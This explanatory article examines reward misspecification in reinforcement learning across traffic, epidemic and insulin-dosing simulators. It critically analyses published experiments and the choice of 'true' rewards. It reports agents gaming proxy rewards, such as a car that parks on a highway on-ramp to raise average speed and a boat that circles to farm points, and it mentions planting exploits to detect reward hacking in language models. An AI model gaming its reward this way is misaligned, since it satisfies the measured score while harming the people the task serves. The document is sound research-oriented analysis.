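# Reward misspecification in simulated epidemic control, traffic flow and glucose regulation

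## What is a misspecified reward, and why study it in a simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and receiving a score, called the *reward*, at each step. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward. If that rule departs from what its writer wants, the reward is *misspecified*, and the program may learn to score well while behaving badly. Since 2022, researchers have studied this problem in three simulated settings in particular: autonomous cars merging onto a highway, a government setting COVID-19 restrictions, and an insulin pump for a person with type 1 diabetes.

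### How an agent learns from reward

The *agent* is the program that makes decisions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At every time step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulator that describes the body of a patient with an insulin pump by 13 numbers. The action is a dose of insulin, and the next state is the same body five minutes later, possibly after a meal. The agent sees an *observation* rather than the 13 numbers. The observation consists of four hours of noisy readings from a wearable glucose sensor and the doses the agent gave over the same hours.

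A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses. In these settings it is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and puts out a probability for each possible action. One run of a policy, written down as a sequence of states and actions, is a *trajectory*. The policy's *return* is the sum of rewards it can expect over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

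J(π, R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, R is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets γ to 0.99 in all three settings. At that value, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as the same reward now. For an insulin pump whose dose is set every five minutes, 69 steps is a little under six hours.

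The agent learns by trial and error. It runs its current policy many times, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to better returns than expected more probable. Nobody shows the agent a correct action, so apart from choosing a starting policy, the designer can convey what they want only through the reward.

### The true reward and its stand-in

The *true reward* measures what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the score the agent trains on. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the best policy by the proxy earns a lower true return than the best policy by the true reward. This definition includes proxies whose shortfall is too small to notice. *Reward hacking* is the harmful case, in which the agent raises its proxy reward through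 behaviour that does badly on the true reward. The threshold for doing badly depends on the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues set it at the performance of a familiar reference policy.

An early example comes from the video game CoastRunners. Most people understand its goal as finishing a boat race ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on the score, assuming it reflected how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

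The game's makers could presumably have awarded points for finishing. In practical tasks, a better reward is often harder to find because some harms are hard to measure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but cannot easily measure it, so they use clicks or watch time instead.

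People disagree about how heavily to weigh other harms. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) built the epidemic simulator that later work uses, and they had to decide how heavily to penalize lockdown. Their simulated town has 1,000 people and ten hospital beds for the critically ill. Their reward penalizes one day with five more critically ill patients than beds as much as two days of the strictest restrictions. Many people would weigh the two differently. Kompella and colleagues called their scale for the restrictions arbitrary and wrote that real policymakers would put in real economic costs. Their reward has no term for the political damage a lockdown might cause.

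A designer can also forget, or nearly forget, to penalise a bad outcome. Fox and colleagues used the negative of a medical risk index as their agent's reward, so every reward was negative. A run stopped early if the patient's glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 milligrams per decilitre. Taken alone, this reward favours an agent that brings the patient to one of these dangerous extremes as fast as possible, because the penalties then stop. Fox and colleagues saw the problem and subtracted 100,000 from any run that ended that way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which people misjudge how small rewards, like the points in the lagoon, add up over a long run.

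Proxies can look reasonable when people write them. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a designer imagines a range of ordinary behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal within that range. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the traffic simulator, describes the average velocity of all vehicles as a typical concern of people who plan and run road systems. But training does not stay within the range of behaviour the designer had in mind.

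### Three kinds of mistake

Pan and colleagues sort proxies by what is wrong with them. Suppose the true reward for a road network is

R = −(average commute time) − w × (acceleration),

where acceleration stands for carbon emissions and the weight w sets how much they matter. *Misweighting* means counting the right things in the wrong proportions, as when a proxy has too small a w and so underpenalises emissions. An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to stand for the same goal, or leaves one out: average speed might take the place of commute time. A *scope* misspecification measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, so that a city which monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

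Of the nine proxies Pan and colleagues wrote, four are misweightings, four are ontological misspecifications and one is a misspecification of scope, so their findings about scope rest on a single traffic experiment. The categories also overlap. The paper classes a COVID reward without political cost as ontological, but omitting a term is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the reward could also be called a misweighting. The classification is useful for describing a proxy, but I would not expect it to predict much on its own about how an agent will behave.

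 In their own traffic experiments, one misweighting did harm and another did not.

### One agent, two rewards

To find out what a bad reward does, Pan and colleagues write both the proxy reward and the true reward themselves. They train an agent on the proxy, then run the finished policy and score it by the true reward. Later experiments keep this design and add comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues train another agent directly on the true reward, which no one could do in practice, to see how well an agent can do the task. They also score a *reference policy*, which is familiar and acceptable but not optimal, such as an imitation of human driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescale the results so that the reference policy gets 0 and the agent trained on the true reward gets 1. A negative score means that the designer would have done better to keep the reference policy.

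Two papers from 2026 still use this design. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies it to the traffic and epidemic simulators. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* applies it to small grid worlds and simulated robots, and compares each agent's true performance with the return the agent observes.

The true reward in these experiments is simply the one the experimenters chose to call true. In the glucose setting, Pan and colleagues use the expected monetary cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues do the reverse, as do Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. A policy that protects the patient at great expense therefore counts as a failure in Pan and colleagues' 2022 experiments and a success in the later ones.

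The design needs a simulator, first because researchers must be able to compute the true reward. Pan and colleagues note that on real roads or in a real epidemic, the true reward may be observable only occasionally or never. Kompella and colleagues' simulator keeps an exact count of infections for evaluation, while the agent gets only noisy test results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that reward hacking is also hard to measure reliably in language models, and that benchmarks for it are scarce. Its remedy is to plant exploits in an environment so that a program can tell for certain whether a model has used them.

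Failure also has to be harmless, because the experiment is designed to produce it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, observe that in many real domains safety concerns rule out collecting many examples of poor behaviour. A hospital, for example, would not let an agent experiment on patients to find out what happens when a penalty is missing from its reward.

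Chance also affects the results. Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce quite different policies, so a single bad outcome proves little. Laidlaw and colleagues train each version of an agent five times. Fox and colleagues used more than 2.1 million hours (about 240 years) of data from 30 simulated patients.

### From grid worlds to roads, epidemics and patients

Researchers had simulated reward hacking before 2022, but often in toy environments. Pan and colleagues list a 10-by-10 grid for navigation, a 3-by-3 boat race and a 5-by-7 garden in which a robot waters tomatoes. The fault in such environments is typically a bad sensor. In the garden, a robot that stands in the sprinkler perceives every tomato as watered and collects the reward. These environments show clearly that hacking can happen, but they are poorly suited to studying when it starts or whether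 more capable agents do more of it. The designer has built in one obvious exploit, so a larger network has little else to find.

To answer those questions, Pan and colleagues looked for environments with complex actions, observations and dynamics, and with several goals to balance. They used simulators that other groups had built for other purposes. The traffic simulator puts a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, and *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018) had turned it into standard tasks. The glucose simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Nobody built these simulators to make reward hacking look likely, which counts in favour of the results, though Pan and colleagues did write the faulty rewards by hand. They also included an Atari game. Both Laidlaw and colleagues and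 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped the game, kept the other three settings, and brought back the tomato garden as a simple illustration.

The dimensions and run lengths in this table come from the 2025 experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

| Setting | Who acts | What the agent observes | Action | Length of a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Controller of a fleet of autonomous cars | Positions and speeds of its own cars and their nearest neighbours (50 numbers) | An acceleration for each car (10 numbers) | 300 steps |
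| COVID-19 | Government | Noisy test results and related statistics (312 numbers) | Raise, lower or keep the current stage of restrictions, out of five | 192 steps, one per day |
| Glucose | Controller of an insulin pump | Four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses (96 numbers) | Size of the insulin dose | 5,760 steps of five minutes, or 20 days |

Run lengths vary between papers. Pan and colleagues used 270 steps for traffic and 200 for COVID-19 when they tested ways of detecting bad policies. Kompella and colleagues trained on runs of 120 days, and Flow's documentation lists 750 steps for its original merging task. A return is the sum of the rewards over a run, so raw returns from different papers are not comparable, even when the simulator is the same.

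## What does a traffic controller do when it is rewarded for average speed?

An agent rewarded for the average speed of all cars can learn to stop on a highway on-ramp and stay there. The cars on the highway then drive faster because nobody merges in front of them, while the people on the ramp never arrive. Pan and colleagues found this behaviour in 2022, and later papers that use the same simulator also discuss it.

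### The simulator and its drivers

The traffic experiments run on SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each vehicle individually. Flow is software built on SUMO that lets a learning agent control some of the vehicles. Wu and colleagues built it to study the period when autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. They split a traffic task into parts that a researcher can swap, such as the road network, the driving rule for each kind of vehicle, and the measure of success. In one of their tasks, on a single lane, a small neural network eliminated the stop-and-go waves that human driving commonly produces. Autonomous cars can therefore help the human drivers around them, at least in simulation, which is the reason to train such a controller.

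The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. It gives a driver's acceleration as

acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)² ]

with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car in front, and Δv is how fast the driver is closing that gap. Because of the 1 in the brackets, a driver at rest with nothing ahead accelerates at the maximum rate, a. The second term grows with speed and cancels the 1 when the driver reaches the desired speed v₀. The exponent δ, usually 4, keeps the acceleration strong until the driver is fairly close to that speed. The third term compares s*, the gap the driver wants, with the actual gap s. To get s*, we add a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a preferred time T, and an allowance for closing in on a slower car,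 which depends on the comfortable braking rate b.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 28 metres per second and wants to reach 30, with illustrative settings of a = 1, b = 1.5, T = 1, s₀ = 2 and δ = 4. On an open road, the driver accelerates gently, at 0.24 metres per second squared. If a car then merges 60 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, the desired gap jumps to 121 metres, about twice the actual gap, and the driver brakes at 3.9 metres per second squared. Anyone following closely has to brake too, so one merging car can slow a whole line of traffic for a while.

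The policy replaces this formula only in the autonomous cars. Pan and colleagues use two road networks. In the merge network, an on-ramp joins a straight highway. In the bottleneck network, one to four autonomous cars and 10 to 20 human-driven cars travel along a road that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

### The true reward and four substitutes

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* lists the terms of the true reward as commute time (weight 1), acceleration (1) and headway, the gap to the car in front (0.1). The proxy reward replaces commute time with speed and leaves the other terms and all the weights unchanged, so any difference between the two scores comes from that substitution.

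For a reward on the same simulator with the same weights on acceleration and headway, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues printed the formulas in their 2026 paper:

headway term = sum of min( hᵢ / vᵢ − 1, 0 ) over the autonomous cars that are moving

acceleration term = min( 0.1 − average of |aᵢ|, 0 )

Here hᵢ, vᵢ and aᵢ are the gap, speed and acceleration of autonomous car i. Dividing the gap by the speed gives the gap in seconds, and a car with a gap of at least one second receives no penalty. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 15 metres has a gap of 0.75 seconds, so its penalty is 0.25, which becomes 0.025 after multiplying by the weight of 0.1. The acceleration term penalises only the part of the average acceleration above 0.1, without scaling it down.

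The headway and acceleration terms, which should make driving safe and smooth, do not discourage an agent from stopping. The headway sum skips cars that are not moving, and a parked car does not accelerate, so neither term penalizes a parked car. If anything, the two terms slightly favour stopping.

Pan and colleagues tried four proxies for traffic and recorded whether the true reward fell as they trained larger networks on each.

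| Proxy reward | Kind of mistake | Did the true reward fall? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too small a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Too small a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes |
| Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes |

Three of the four proxies did harm, though the count is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because it depends on whether one looks at the trend or at individual policies. For a separate benchmark in the same paper, one author compared the true rewards of trained policies and labelled each policy acceptable or problematic. Among policies trained on misweighted rewards, 7 of 10 on the merge and 9 of 12 in the bottleneck were labelled problematic, so a proxy can evidently produce some poor policies on either network.

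Pan and colleagues describe the cars' behavior only for the speed proxy. The proxy that measures speed near the merge might lead to similar behavior, since an agent could keep that stretch fast by holding cars back somewhere else.

### The blocked ramp, step by step

On the merge network with the speed proxy, small neural networks learned to join the highway and slowed the other cars slightly as they did so. Larger networks found something that scored better:

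1. The autonomous car stops on the ramp before it reaches the highway. The cars behind it have to stop too.
2. Drivers on the highway no longer meet merging cars. Their gaps stay long, the braking term in their formula stays small, and they settle near the speed they want.
3. The average speed of all cars rises, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp.
4. The cars on the ramp never arrive. Their commute times grow for as long as the simulation runs, and the proxy has no term for commute time.

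Average speed can rise even while several cars stand still. In an invented example, 24 cars are all travelling at 20 metres per second. If 4 of them stop on the ramp and the other 20 speed up to 28, the average becomes 20 × 28 / 24 = 23.3, so the proxy improves by a sixth. The agent gains from stopping the 4 cars as long as the other 20 exceed 24 metres per second. If 12 of the 24 cars were on the ramp, the rest would have to exceed 40 metres per second, so blocking the ramp would lower the average. The exploit therefore depends on the ramp carrying a small share of the traffic.

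Blocking the ramp can lengthen the average commute even though it raises the average speed. Suppose each of the 24 cars has a kilometre to go. At 20 metres per second, the trip takes 50 seconds. With the ramp blocked, the 20 highway cars need about 36 seconds each and together save 286 seconds. Delaying each of the 4 ramp cars by about 71 seconds cancels that saving. If the ramp cars are still waiting after ten minutes, the average trip has lasted 130 seconds and is getting longer.

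This happens because travel time is inversely proportional to speed. Stopping a car that was doing 20 metres per second can lower the average speed of 24 cars by at most 0.83 metres per second, but it can add any amount of time to the average commute. Speed is therefore a poor stand-in for commute time when a car has almost stopped, and human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out.

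Laidlaw and colleagues compared three policies by their true reward. Their reference policy, a network that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model rather than recordings of real people, earned about −2,280. An agent trained directly on the true reward earned −930, while the agent trained on average speed earned a median of −57,380 over five training runs. On a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and the agent trained on the true reward scores 1, the agent trained on average speed scores about −41.

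Nearly all of that loss must come from commute time, because the acceleration and headway terms, if they have the form given above, could hardly lower the reward by more than a couple of thousand points over a run of 300 steps. Commute time and acceleration have the same nominal weight in the true reward, but their scales differ so much that commute time dominates once a driver gets stuck.

It also matters how the reward measures speed. The 2026 formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for one of their traffic rewards does not use the plain average. It sets a target speed and takes

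speed term = 1 − (typical deviation from the target) / (target),

with a floor of zero, where the typical deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation. Squaring makes one stopped car count for much more than several slightly slow ones. With a target of 30 metres per second, the invented traffic above scores 0.67 when all 24 cars do 20, and 0.59 when 4 of them are parked and the others do 28. This version of the reward prefers the open ramp. The protection is limited, though. If merging had slowed all the cars to 10 metres per second, the open ramp would score only 0.33, and blocking it would pay again.

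### Do researchers write rewards like this in earnest?

Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty rewards on purpose, so their experiments cannot show how often people make such mistakes when they are trying not to. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards that other researchers had used in published work. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at a top conference or journal in robotics or machine learning. For ten of them, they tried to establish the complete reward, usually by corresponding at length with the authors. They then applied eight "sanity checks" to the rewards. Most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks.

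The first check looks for *reward shaping*, which means rewarding behaviour that the designer believes will lead to good driving, instead of rewarding good outcomes. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this and thought 2 more arguably did, though they admit the classification is subjective when a paper does not discuss shaping. The rewarded behaviours included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping the wheel straight and not changing lanes. Each is usually a good idea, but not always. For example, a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

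One of the three traffic proxies that Pan and colleagues found harmful penalises lane changes less than the true reward does. By the standard of Knox and colleagues, a lane-change penalty is a hint about how to drive, so it needs a good justification before it belongs in a true reward. These critics might therefore not accept the true reward against which this proxy was judged harmful. The blocked ramp does not have this problem, because hardly anyone would dispute that people on a ramp should eventually reach their destinations.

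Designers shape rewards by adding intermediate ones, which can speed up learning. Much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, and an agent rewarded only at the end of a long trip has trouble working out which of its thousands of actions helped. However, intermediate rewards can also change which policy is best, and the designer may notice the faster learning but not that the best performance the agent can reach has dropped. Some shaping methods guarantee that the best policies stay the same. To use them, a designer has to write down the true reward separately from the intermediate rewards, and Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the scores on both.

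The second check is whether the reward ranks two trajectories the same way people do when people agree on which is better. Average speed fails this check in the invented example. People would choose the run in which all 24 cars arrive, but its average speed is 20, compared with 23.3 for the run with the blocked ramp. A designer can discover this without training an agent, but has to think of the parked car first. Training is useful partly because an agent can find trajectories that its designer did not think of.

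For the third check, the designer works out how much risk the reward would make worthwhile and compares it with the risk that people accept. The three-term reward of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues looks doubtful on this check. It gives 0 for a step with a collision, but a step with enough harsh acceleration can score below 0, so within a single step, crashing can score higher than driving roughly. Whether an agent could gain more total reward by crashing depends on what happens after the crash and on how hard the cars can accelerate.

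Another check is to look for outcomes the reward leaves out. Knox and colleagues list many that matter in driving, including collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. The true reward in the traffic simulator covers only a few of these. It works well as a standard for judging an experiment, but it would itself be misspecified on a real road.

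Knox and colleagues judge a reward without reference to any particular learning algorithm, so they can show that faults are common in published work, but not how much harm each fault does once an agent optimises the reward. Pan and colleagues measure that harm, but for faults they invented. The papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed also concern a different task, driving a car well. A car trained only to complete its own trip would gain no reward by parking on the ramp, whereas the Flow controller manages a few cars for the benefit of everyone on the road.

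### Which traffic reward is the true one?

Researchers have not agreed recently on which traffic reward to treat as the true one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) test methods for writing rewards without running the simulator. They compare the results with two "ground-truth" rewards for traffic: the three-term reward with the target speed, and the mean speed of all vehicles, the quantity that led Pan and colleagues' agent to block the ramp.

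This choice does no harm to their experiment, which tests whether a method can recover a given reward, whatever that reward is. But it affects how to read the results. In one comparison, they had Gemini 3, a Google language model, write a reward function from a description of the task. They then ranked 500 simulated runs by the model's reward and by the ground truth, and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the ground truth was mean speed, the correlation was 0.67 with no description of the goal, 0.94 with a description like one a careful person might write, and 1.00 with a very detailed one. When the ground truth was the three-term reward, the correlation was only 0.27 with the careful description and 0.17 with the very detailed one.

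The language model was much better at reproducing the simple reward than the one that balances speed against safe distances and smooth driving. Mean speed is easy to describe and compute, which is also why a human designer might choose it. A correlation of 1.00 means that the model wrote the requested reward correctly, but an agent trained on that reward could still leave its car parked on the ramp.

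## What does a lockdown policy do when political cost is left out of its reward?

An agent penalised for critical illness and restrictions, but not for political cost, learns to tighten the rules before there is much sign of an epidemic. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, tightening early kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The policy still scored badly on their true reward, which penalises a government for tightening the rules while few people are ill. Many people would defend this policy, unlike the one that blocked the ramp.

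### How the disease spreads in the simulator

The epidemic simulator, PandemicSimulator, follows each person in a town separately. Its standard town of 1,000 people has 300 homes, five offices, four grocery stores, one school and one hospital. Every hour, each person may move to another place and meet some of the people there. If a susceptible person meets several infectious people in a day, the chance of catching the virus is

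1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

where a₁ is how easily the first of them passes on the virus, a₂ the second, and so on. These values vary around 0.03, so ten such meetings in a day give a chance of about 26%. Masks multiply each value by 0.6 and better hygiene by 0.8, which together bring the chance down to 13.5%. If distancing rules also halve the number of meetings, it falls to 7%.

The illness follows a modified SEIR model, in which people move through susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered *compartments*. Kompella and colleagues split the infected compartment further. An exposed person becomes infectious after about three days and spends another 2.3 days without symptoms. Then 57% of people develop symptoms, and the rest never do. Most recover within three to five days, but some need a hospital bed. Among people with symptoms, the share who need a bed rises from less than 0.1% of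 children to about a quarter of people aged 65 and over. Critically ill people are more likely to die once the hospital's ten beds are full.

When Kompella and colleagues ran the simulator with no restrictions, everyone caught the virus and infections peaked around day 25. The government sees infections only through daily tests, which reach about 2% of people without symptoms, 30% of people with symptoms and everyone who is critically ill. The agent's data therefore understate the epidemic and lag behind it.

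Pan and colleagues say the town's population and infection rates are based on data from Austin, Texas, but in the tables Kompella and colleagues published, only the lengths of hospital stays come from Austin. The ages follow the US population, the infection rate loosely matches Sweden's first wave, and the contact rates are best guesses.

### Five stages of restriction

Each day the agent raises the stage of restrictions by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged. The last column of the table gives the penalty for one day at each stage. The proxy and true rewards use the same penalties.

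| Stage | Sick people stay home, better hygiene | Masks | Cut in contacts | Largest gathering (for people at high risk) | Closed | Penalty per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | No | None | No limit | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | No | None | 50 (25) | Nothing | 0.0125 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 30% | 25 (10) | School, hair salons | 0.035 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 50% | None allowed | School, hair salons | 0.065 |
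| 4 | Yes | Yes | 70% | None allowed | School, hair salons, offices, retail stores | 0.1 |

Going from no restrictions to the strictest ones takes four days, and the virus keeps spreading in the meantime. An agent therefore has to start tightening restrictions early to have a strict lockdown in place in time.

Kompella and colleagues compared their trained agent with several fixed plans. The best of these kept restrictions off until ten people were infected, imposed stage 4 for 30 days, and then relaxed the rules, with ten days at each intermediate stage. The trained agent beat it on every measure they plotted. The agent switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4 for a while around day 40, and on the way down it stayed at stage 2 before reopening the school. Their reward had no political term, and they presented the result as a success. However, they also assumed that the government would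 not act until at least five people were infected.

### Two rewards that differ by one term

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues printed both rewards in their 2026 paper. The proxy reward for one day is

proxy = −10 C − 0.1 (s / 4)^1.5 − 0.02 × (size of the change in s)

where C is the share of the population in critical condition and s is the stage. Pan and colleagues describe the first term as the number of infections, but the printed formula counts only critical cases. The true reward subtracts a political cost:

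true = proxy − 10 P

On a day when the government raises the stage,

P = ( (0.005 − ρ) / 0.005 )²

where ρ is the share of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead the day before. P is zero if ρ is 0.005 or more, and it is also zero on any day when the stage stays the same or falls. In a town of 1,000, raising the stage by one therefore costs 10 points when nobody is ill, 6.4 when one person is, 3.6 for two people, 1.6 for three, 0.4 for four, and nothing for five or more.

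Suppose two people in the town were infected yesterday, nobody is critically ill, and the government moves from stage 0 to stage 1.

| Term | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical cases | 0 | 0 |
| Level of restriction | −0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| Change of stage | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Political cost | Left out | −3.6 |
| Total for the day | −0.0325 | −3.6325 |

If the government instead waits until ten people are infected and one more is critically ill, the same step scores −0.0425 under both rewards.

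The political term is very large compared with the others. Tightening by one stage when nobody is ill incurs the same penalty as 100 days at the strictest stage, and a larger one than an entire epidemic. By a very rough estimate from the simulator's hospital rates, an epidemic with no restrictions would put 50 of the 1,000 people in hospital for about ten days each. Each critically ill person adds a penalty of 0.01 points a day, so the total would be about 5 points, half the penalty for one early tightening.

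The political cost applies only on days when the stage goes up, so a government could keep the town at stage 4 for months after the last case without incurring any. Deaths also lower the political cost of tightening, because ρ permanently includes the dead. After five deaths in a town of 1,000, the government can tighten at any time without political cost. Neither reward penalises the deaths themselves, and a critically ill patient who dies no longer counts towards C.

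### What the trained policies did

Pan and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger neural network trained on the proxy. The larger network tightened the rules much sooner, and intensive-care use was still low when it reached its strictest stage. Acting early also meant fewer restrictions overall, so the larger network did well on both things the proxy measures. But its true reward was low because it had tightened the rules while there was little public sign of infection. In Pan and colleagues' labelled benchmark, 6 of the 13 policies trained without political cost in the reward were problematic.

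Later papers describe the behaviour differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the agent keeps restrictions high even at low infection rates. In their 2026 paper they go further and summarise the reward without political cost as one that encourages strict rules. But the formula in that paper penalises strict stages exactly as much as the true reward does, so it does not encourage them. An agent trained on it has a reason to keep strict rules only as long as they prevent enough critical cases.

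The two rewards penalize tightening differently, and an agent can tighten more than once. If it relaxes the rules by one stage while almost nobody is ill and tightens them again a few days later, the proxy subtracts 0.04 points for the two changes, while the true reward can subtract another 10. The proxy therefore barely penalizes repeated adjustments. A low true reward could come from one early lockdown or from repeated small adjustments during quiet periods. If the government has to wait for five infections, as in the original experiments, the first tightening in a town of 1,000 has no political cost, and only the later adjustments could have a large one.

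The scores that Laidlaw and colleagues report suggest that political cost accounts for most of the reward lost by an agent trained on the proxy. That agent earned a median true reward of −29.57, while an agent trained on the true reward earned −2.65. The proxy only leaves out the penalty for political cost, so the second agent must score at least −2.65 on the proxy too. If the first agent learned to do at least as well on the proxy, illness, restrictions and changes of stage account for no more than about 2.65 points of its loss, and political cost accounts for the remaining 27 or so. The penalty for one tightening is at most 10 points, so the agent must have tightened restrictions at least three times when few people were ill.

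Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policy, which imitates a mixture of hand-written plans and real governments' strategies, had a true reward of −12.26. The agent trained on the proxy scores about −1.8 on the rescaled measure, compared with about −41 for traffic, so the damage is much milder here. The best remedy they tried, a penalty for departing from the reference policy, reached a true reward of about −10, which undoes most of the loss but is only slightly better than the reference policy.

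Pan and colleagues also tried a proxy that underweights health but, by their definition of misweighting, still includes political cost. The true reward did not fall as they trained larger networks on this proxy, so they count it as a case without harm. The sizes of the terms probably explain this. Even an agent that ignored health and let the epidemic run would lose only about 5 points by the rough estimate above, and the political term would still discourage it from tightening too early.

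That is a reason to be careful with the word "harm". Pan and colleagues do not describe what these agents did, but a policy that sent 50 people in 1,000 to hospital could score quite well on this true reward. If the estimate is about right, doing nothing would even score better than the reference policy.

### Is early action a mistake?

Pan and colleagues argue that restrictions without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest, citing an article by Peter Boettke and Benjamin Powell on the political economy of the pandemic. The simulator may also make early action look better than it is. Simulated people have a 99% chance of obeying the rules each hour, no matter how strict the rules are or how few people are ill. Real people might be less patient with a lockdown when they know nobody who is sick. If so, early rules would prevent fewer infections than they do in the simulator, and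 a political penalty is a crude way to correct for this.

The agent also has an unfair advantage over a real government. Every run starts with a few infected people, and without restrictions the virus spreads through the town. Over many runs, the agent can learn that two cases are the start of an epidemic. A real government with two cases does not know whether they will start one, and if it locked down every time, many lockdowns would be unnecessary. So waiting for more evidence can be sensible even for a government that does not worry about its popularity.

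However, early action is close to what epidemiology recommends. Kompella and colleagues, who include epidemiologists, write that the ideal way to minimise the spread of a new disease is to stop all non-essential contact and quarantine infected people until the last one recovers. They also write that the window for doing this at little economic cost is very small. A government that waits until the public can see the epidemic may well miss it. The larger network's policy produced less critical illness and fewer restrictions on average, and many voters would presumably choose that outcome if they could see both.

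Pan and colleagues' experiment with testing gives another reason to question the true reward. When they increased the share of the population tested at random, the agent's proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly. They present this as a sign that a better-informed agent does more damage. A health official might reply that testing is meant to catch outbreaks sooner, so a measure that gets worse with more testing should be re-examined.

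Much of this disagreement depends on why political cost matters. If it matters because people will disobey or riot, as with the unrest that Pan and colleagues mention, it belongs in the simulator. Researchers could make compliance fall when rules arrive before visible illness, then check whether early lockdowns still work. If it matters because a government should not restrict people without a reason they can see for themselves, it belongs in the reward, and somebody has to decide how much illness to accept to avoid such restrictions. The printed weight of 10 makes one premature tightening worse than an uncontrolled epidemic, a trade-off few people would accept.

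I think the experiment is good evidence that an agent will ignore a cost left out of its reward, because that result doesn't depend on whether the true reward gives the cost the right weight. It is much weaker evidence that the policy would be bad for the town. The policy counts as reward hacking under the definition Laidlaw and colleagues use because it scores below the reference policy on the true reward, but that classification is only as convincing as the true reward itself.

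Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) treat the rewards with and without political cost as two goals that somebody might have, without favoring either, as they do with the two traffic rewards. When Gemini 3 worked from a careful person's description of the reward without political cost, its ranking of simulated runs had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct ranking. The match was much worse for the reward with political cost, even though the description included an explicit warning against tightening restrictions while infections are low. It was still worse when a more detailed description gave the trade-offs in numbers.

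## What does an insulin controller do when health and money are weighed wrongly?

The third test bed involves a trade-off between a patient's health and the cost of treatment. When Pan and colleagues trained agents to minimise health risk, a larger neural network reduced the risk further than a smaller one but used more insulin. They counted this as a failure because it made treatment more expensive. Later researchers swapped the two rewards and trained an agent to minimise cost. It saved insulin by letting the patient's glucose rise far above the healthy range.

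### Why insulin is hard to dose

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes cannot produce it. Taking too little leaves their glucose high (*hyperglycaemia*), which leads to chronic complications, while taking too much makes it fall too low (*hypoglycaemia*), which can lead to coma or death. Hypoglycaemia is the more acute danger because one large dose without a meal can cause it quickly. Fox and colleagues treat 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre as the healthy range, and all glucose values below are in that unit.

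Insulin from a pump keeps working for hours, and a dose can't be taken back. If a controller gives a dose after one high reading and another after the next, both may still be acting once the meal has worn off. To help with this, *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives its agent running estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body, each of which fades exponentially. The agent in Fox and colleagues' experiments must infer both from its four hours of readings and doses.

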